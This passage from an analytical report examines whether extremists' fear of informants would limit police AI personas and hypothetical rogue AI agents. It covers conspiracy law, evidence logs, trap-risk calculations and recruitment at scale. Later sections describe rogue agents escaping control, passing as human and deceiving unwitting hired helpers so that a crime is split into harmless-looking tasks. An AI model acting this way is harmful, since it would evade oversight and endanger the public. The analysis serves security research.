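Pretending to be an AI would also limit the charges prosecutors could bring. Conspiracy requires a person to join an agreement knowingly, intending that someone will carry out the crime, according to an article on the legal site Just Security. US federal courts have long held that a suspect cannot conspire with government agents alone. If the only other party were a police persona, there would be no conspiracy, whether an officer or a model wrote its messages. Prosecutors would need a second human plotter or a different charge.

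The material support law that prosecutors used against Akhtar and most other Islamic State defendants covers only support for organisations that the US government has banned, and rogue AI agents are not among them. A man who sent money to a persona that claimed to serve nobody might not have broken this law. Another federal law covers support for particular terrorist crimes, whoever commits them, but prosecutors would have to prove that he knew or intended that the money would support such a crime.

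The police could avoid this difficulty by having the persona claim to work for the Islamic State. It would then be a fake recruiter with an unusual backstory, and a suspicious plotter would have a second claim to doubt. Otherwise the police would have to wait until he took a substantial step towards an attack of his own. That would strengthen the case against him but give him more chance to escape.

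Developers may also build models that refuse the role. *Law-Following AI* (2025) is about designing AI agents to obey human laws, because agents that broke them could severely endanger life, liberty and the rule of law. Undercover officers sometimes have legal permission to do things that would otherwise be crimes. A law-following model would need to know when such permission applied and whether the person claiming to have it was really a police officer. If a password or a line of instructions were enough to convince the model, criminals would soon try using it too.

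### Evidence that survives trial

A full log of the conversation could help both the defence, which would search it for signs of pressure, and the prosecution, which would look for the moment the defendant first proposed violence. But Criminal Legal News points out that nobody outside the police knows whether Overwatch's logs carry digital signatures, which would reveal any tampering, or whether detectives can leave messages out. An incomplete log could be worse than none if it showed a jury the suspect's threats without the messages that prompted them.

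Some police software already leaves such gaps. Laperruque reports that Draft One, a program that writes police reports from body camera footage, does not track which parts of a report officers have edited, so nobody can check how often the AI made mistakes. If a persona worked the same way, a court could not tell whether a crucial message came from the model or from an officer's edit.

SCSP recommends much fuller records, including a short explanation of each message that the system would write and hide from the target. Its example is "target showed hesitation about money, so I reassured him about payment". That note is useful to a supervisor in espionage, but in a criminal trial it would be written evidence that the state had noticed a man's reluctance and tried to overcome it. This might tempt the police to keep fewer notes, although good notes could equally show that a suspect had needed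 no encouragement.

Another Criminal Legal News article describes a case in which a court refused to admit video that a witness had enhanced with AI. The software had added information that was not in the original frames, and the court feared a confusing trial within a trial about how it worked. A chat log is different because it contains the persona's actual messages, as the suspect read them. The objection would apply more directly to an AI-written summary or translation of the log.

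*Truth and Technology*, a law article in the University of Pennsylvania's repository, argues that courts should treat any confession as involuntary if the police obtained it with evidence fabricated by AI. The proposal concerns suspects in custody, so it would not cover a man chatting online at home. But if a police persona sent him a convincing fake video of an accomplice or of another successful attack, his lawyer could argue that the video had also overcome his will.

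Evidence from ANOM has fared better in court. In January 2025 Germany's highest criminal court ruled that prosecutors could use messages from the phones, even though the European country that collected them for the FBI wanted to remain anonymous. Defendants still objected to the secrecy, but the police had supplied only the phones, and the criminals wrote the messages to one another.

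## Scenario analysis: whether suspicion would limit work with a rogue AI agent

Suppose the unknown account that wrote to the man in the chat group belonged to a rogue AI agent that really could help him. Nobody has documented such an offer, so any prediction of his response must be inferred from cases involving human handlers, ordinary chatbots and AI agents with harmless jobs.

The agent is still hypothetical, though Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, writes that full escape by an AI system may be close. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) notes that today's agents typically depend on computing and tools that a human operator provides. An agent that overcame this dependence and set out to support an attack would still need people to work with it.

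### An AI may still belong to the police

Since police departments can buy AI personas, proof that the man's contact was an AI would not rule out a trap. Receiving money from it would not rule one out either, because he would learn only that the agent could spend money, not who else had access to it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) rejects some companies' claim that a cryptocurrency wallet makes an AI agent autonomous, because a wallet lets an agent pay without a person approving each payment but does not make it any harder to shut down. Whoever administers its servers can still switch it off.

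An agent that was independent when it first wrote to the plotter might later come under police control. Investigators who found the computer it ran on could leave it running and read its messages, including the old ones. There is no known case of this with a rogue agent, but a careful plotter would have to allow for it. The chance of a trap, p in the decision rule, therefore covers both the possibility that the police sent the agent and the possibility that they take it over later.

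### Advice from a local model

A plotter who only wants advice has less reason to take that risk, because he can get advice from an AI system he chose himself. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) compares AI with manuals and human mentors. A manual cannot answer questions, and every conversation with a mentor might expose the plotter to an informant. The paper argues that AI offers the adaptability of a mentor with the security of working alone.

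That describes a local model better than a commercial chatbot, whose owner may report conversations to the police, or a rogue agent, which is another unknown contact. A local model cannot be an informant, because nobody sent it to the plotter and it doesn't report to anyone. However, police who seize the computer may find the conversations on it.

Local models are also easy to get. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from an American think tank, counted 368,944 text-generation models free to download on Hugging Face on 26 May 2026. It judged that the newest were probably not far behind those of the large AI companies. The strongest need more computing power than most people own, so a rogue agent with stolen or rented servers might give better answers than a model on a plotter's laptop. But the agents in Palisade's experiment could copy only an open-weight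 model. If real escapes followed the same pattern, a rogue agent offering advice might be running on a model that the plotter could have downloaded.

Some evidence suggests that extremists care about who can read their conversations with AI. In April 2025 the Qiman Electronic Foundation, a media outlet linked to the Islamic State, published a guide in English and Arabic to AI tools and their dangers. According to BISI's *ISIS’s Adoption of Generative AI Tools*, the outlet expressed deep concern in the guide about how these tools collect data. The guide doesn't show whether its readers stopped using commercial chatbots.

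A plotter who refused the agent's advice would probably lose little. In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, the security consultant David Wells (2025) found no public case in which generative AI had given terrorists a capability that would have been hard to get some other way. He called their use of it "largely ad hoc and experimental", and noted that organised criminals had taken it up much faster. The Combating Terrorism Center's May 2026 article *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* also found limited evidence that generative AI significantly improved terrorists' capabilities. Both judgments rest on past cases, and models have improved quickly. But better models would make both rogue agents and locally run models more useful.

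### Money, purchases and accomplices

A persistent agent would be most useful to a plotter for tasks that a local model can't do, such as holding money, buying things and staying in touch with several people for months. These are also the tasks in which a trap would do the plotter the most harm.

Kempkey and colleagues cite a case that shows the danger of buying from a stranger. Grégoire Moutaux, a French far-right extremist, went to Ukraine in 2015 and offered a serviceman €16,000 for weapons and explosives. The serviceman told Ukraine's security service, which let the sale go ahead under its control. It arrested Moutaux at the Polish border in May 2016, and a court convicted him two years later. If an AI agent had done the buying for him, sellers could have reported it in the same way. The police could not have arrested the agent, but they could have waited for whoever came to collect the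 goods.

The decision rule's threshold, B/(B + C), is different for each kind of help. The values below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Help on offer | Gain if genuine (B) | Loss if a trap (C) | Highest acceptable chance of a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, with no other source | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| Advice, with a local model at hand | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| Money | 10 | 90 | 10% |
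| Joint action | 20 | 400 | 5% |

A plotter who put the chance of a trap at 40% would take the agent's advice if he couldn't get it elsewhere, and would refuse everything else on the list. If he had a local model, he would refuse the advice too, even though he was no more suspicious. The local model lowers B because he gains only the advice he couldn't get from it.

The thresholds assume that every contact who is not working for the police is genuine. If many are swindlers, the plotter should be more cautious. Suppose an offer of money has a 5% chance of coming from the police, a 75% chance of coming from a swindler who will never pay, and a 20% chance of being real. The chance of a police trap is half the 10% limit in the table, but his expected gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.05 × 90, or −2.5, even if he loses nothing to swindlers. Since nobody has yet found a self-supporting rogue agent, an account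 that claims to be one today is much more likely to be something else.

Joint action would carry a further risk even if the plotter trusted the agent completely, because the accomplices it found could be informants. If it found him three, and each had a 5% chance of being an informant, the chance that at least one was would be about 14%, nearly three times his limit. Mohamed Jalloh's handler was a real member of the Islamic State and still introduced him to an FBI informant. An AI agent that knew people only through their messages would have no obvious way to screen them better.

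Kempkey and colleagues see more potential for AI to help armed groups work together. They argue that it reduces the risks that now keep such groups apart, including exposure and the difficulty of verifying a partner. An unknown agent seems unlikely to make verification easier, since the groups would first have to verify the agent. The researchers still think AI is unlikely to increase attacks through coordination in the near term, because distrust, ideology and competition would remain. They have low confidence in this part of their analysis because they know of no case in which AI made a new kind of cooperation possible.

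### Writing to thousands of people

Suspicion would be less of an obstacle to an agent that lost little by being refused. Unlike al-Qaeda's recruiters in Saudi Arabia, an agent that approached an undercover officer would lose only an account, and could open another.

At the 2% reply rate in the earlier example, 100,000 messages would get about 2,000 replies. If one in 100 of the people who replied then accepted money or materials, the agent would have 20 recruits, even though 98% of the people it wrote to had ignored it.

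Writing to so many people would also attract attention. If 1% of the accounts on extremist forums belonged to police officers or informants, an agent that wrote to 300 of them at random would have a 95% chance of reaching at least one. The police could then warn the public, ask platforms to remove the agent's accounts, or reply while posing as eager recruits. In the last case, the agent might introduce a real plotter to an officer, so plotters would have good reason to refuse its help. The agent could protect itself by writing to fewer people, but then it would lose the advantage of scale.

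Kenneth Yeo, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, makes the fullest argument that AI agents could win the trust of large numbers of people. His *When AI Agents Recruit* (RSIS, 2026) begins with a human recruiter, Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian who joined the Islamic State in Syria. Wanndy became known as the "Jihadi Celebrity" for the way he talked to sympathisers on Facebook and Telegram, which was more informal than the group's official channels. His influence reportedly helped to radicalise people involved in an attack on a Malaysian bar in June 2016. But this kind of recruitment takes a lot of one person's time.

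Yeo expects AI agents to remove that limit. An "agentic proselytiser", as he calls it, would look for vulnerable people, write to them under invented identities, keep up a personal conversation with each and draw them into private extremist communities. Human recruiters would be free to plan. He thinks AI is already persuasive enough but cannot yet make a credible first contact.

Yeo does not consider whether the recruits might suspect that the friendly stranger worked for the police. That omission matters less for the people he has in mind than for the man in the chat group, because a lonely teenager with no ties to a movement may never have heard its warnings about informants. But Yeo's process ends in private communities, the kind of place where members teach one another to suspect strangers. A recruit might also trust the agent while they talked about his life, then begin to doubt it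 when it asked him to break the law. This is also inference, since no one has followed a recruit through such a process.

Yeo writes that there is no evidence so far of organised use of chatbots for radicalisation. Practitioners interviewed for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* said that extremist recruitment bots already exist. The statements are compatible because the practitioners included chatbots that encourage violence by accident as well as those run by malicious people. One participant gave an example of the accidental kind, a chatbot built to be supportive that tells a would-be attacker to follow his dreams.

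Yeo proposes a law forbidding AI agents from making first contact with people. A rogue agent would not obey it, so platforms and developers would have to enforce it. The law also would not stop people from seeking out a handler. Munir Abdulkader and Emanuel Lutchman both contacted their Islamic State handlers first, and an AI agent that became well known among extremists might attract people in the same way.

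### Passing as human, or admitting to being a machine

An agent need not tell anyone that it is an AI. The best evidence that people would fail to notice comes from RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026 where AI agents can hire people for odd jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 job adverts that were publicly visible on one day that month. Ninety-nine had come through channels meant for software, yet the site labelled all 99 posters as human, so workers had no reliable way to tell whether their employer was a person or an AI.

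The finding concerns labels on a website, so it does not show that an agent could keep up a human identity through months of conversation. Mehta and Deshkumar also could not rule out that people were behind some of the software accounts. Even if an agent could pass as human, it would gain little with experienced extremists, because they have learned to distrust human strangers.

The agent could instead say that it was an AI, since some people in disclosure experiments were more open with machines. It could not have both advantages with the same person. The people most likely to respond would be those who treat any AI as a private tool and never ask who runs it. Some future attackers think of chatbots this way, but nobody knows how many would trust an AI as much if it wrote to them first.

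### Helpers who do not know what they serve

An agent might get around extremists' suspicion by hiring people who are not extremists. Men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton for money without knowing why it was the target, and an agent could hide its purpose in the same way. In Ånestrand's *Rogue Replication Timeline*, rogue AIs that need to pass identity checks get people to help by paying, persuading, deceiving or coercing them, and some of these methods work even if the helper doesn't know whom he is dealing with.

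English law calls someone who unknowingly carries out another person's crime an innocent agent. In an old murder case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She didn't know about the poison and passed the apple to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but not his wife. *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, which discusses the case, warns that an AI agent could divide a crime so that each part looks harmless to the person who carries it out. An AI cannot be tried, so if no human had intended the crime, there might be nobody to convict. A worker who suspected the truth and chose not to ask might still be guilty.

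AI agents have already hired people for harmless work. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* (2026) describes one that was helping to run a convention and paid someone to deliver more beer when it noticed supplies were running low. The 303 adverts that Mehta and Deshkumar studied drew 50,953 applications, though the median pay was $25 and workers saw the task but not its purpose.

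Applications are weaker evidence than finished jobs. Of the 37 adverts marked as completed, 35 had no worker listed as filling the position. One of the researchers applied for a trivial job, which was to follow an Instagram page, and did it, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. Workers will soon stop trusting a human or machine employer that does not pay them.

This route also has limits unrelated to fear of informants. Someone who thinks a job is innocent has no reason to keep it secret and may mention it to a friend, leave a public review or call the police if it starts to look odd. Websites can also screen adverts. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple rules, which flagged 52 of the 303 adverts with only one false alarm, but the site had no such checks. Some jobs are also obviously criminal, even to people who don't know who is behind them. The men in Leyton knew they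 were burning down a building, although they did not know whom they were working for.

An agent's ability to use unwitting helpers for the parts of a plot that look ordinary is therefore the strongest reason to doubt that suspicion would protect the public. The agent would usually still need a knowing accomplice for an act of open violence. No public case shows an AI agent assembling a plot this way on its own initiative.

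### The number of plots and the most capable ones

If careless people are the most likely to answer, an agent that wrote to many people would recruit those who were easier to catch and probably less able. A few of them might still be enough for a simple attack. CSIS reports that guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and that simple methods remain attractive because they work. It also notes that untrained people often fail through stress, inexperience or poor planning. It expects AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent, but not to cause a dramatic increase in sophisticated attacks.

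Kempkey and colleagues calculate the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism by multiplying the rate of attempts, the share that succeed and the severity of successful attacks. Suspicion could affect each factor differently. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who would attempt an attack if they accepted a rogue agent's help, ten are capable and cautious, and the other 90 are careless and less capable.

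| | Capable and cautious | Less capable and careless |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 90 |
| Accept the agent's help | 1 | 45 |
| Success rate with its help | 50% | 4% |
| Successful attacks if everyone accepted | 5 | 3.6 |
| Successful attacks, given suspicion | 0.5 | 1.8 |

In this invented example, suspicion cuts the number of plots from 100 to 46. Successful attacks fall further, from 8.6 to 2.3, because nearly all of the capable people refuse to work with the agent. If a capable attacker does ten times as much harm as a careless one, total harm falls by about 87%. Most of the attacks that still succeed are carried out by people the movement's warnings did not reach.

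The example assumes that people who refuse to work with the agent give up on their attack. Some would go ahead alone or with a local model, so suspicion would prevent fewer attacks than the table implies.

It also assumes that capable people are more cautious, which is plausible but not certain. Al-Qaeda's recruiters in Saudi Arabia were experienced and careful, but Jalloh, who had served in the Army National Guard, still trusted a man his handler recommended. If half of each group accepted the agent's help, successful attacks would fall only by half, from 8.6 to 4.3, and suspicion would protect the most capable plotters no better than anyone else.

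The most complex plots would depend on more than one person's decision. CSIS writes that advanced operations typically need trust, organisation, money and real-world experience, and that AI does not replace the organisation. A study of Indonesian terrorist networks cited by Kempkey and colleagues found that members' trust in operational leaders mattered more than ideology. An agent with the right slogans would lack those relationships. Iran took four decades to build its network of allied armed groups, and the researchers suggest that AI might one day shorten that process by automating messages and logistics. If much of that time went into earning trust, faster messages would save less of it than they suggest.

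Groups sometimes cooperate without much trust. Kempkey and colleagues point to armed groups that make limited exchanges with partners whose ideology they do not share, because each side wants one particular thing. A capable group might deal with a rogue agent in the same way, using it as a supplier and telling it almost nothing. The group would then lose less if the agent turned out to be a trap, but the agent would also play a smaller part in the plot.
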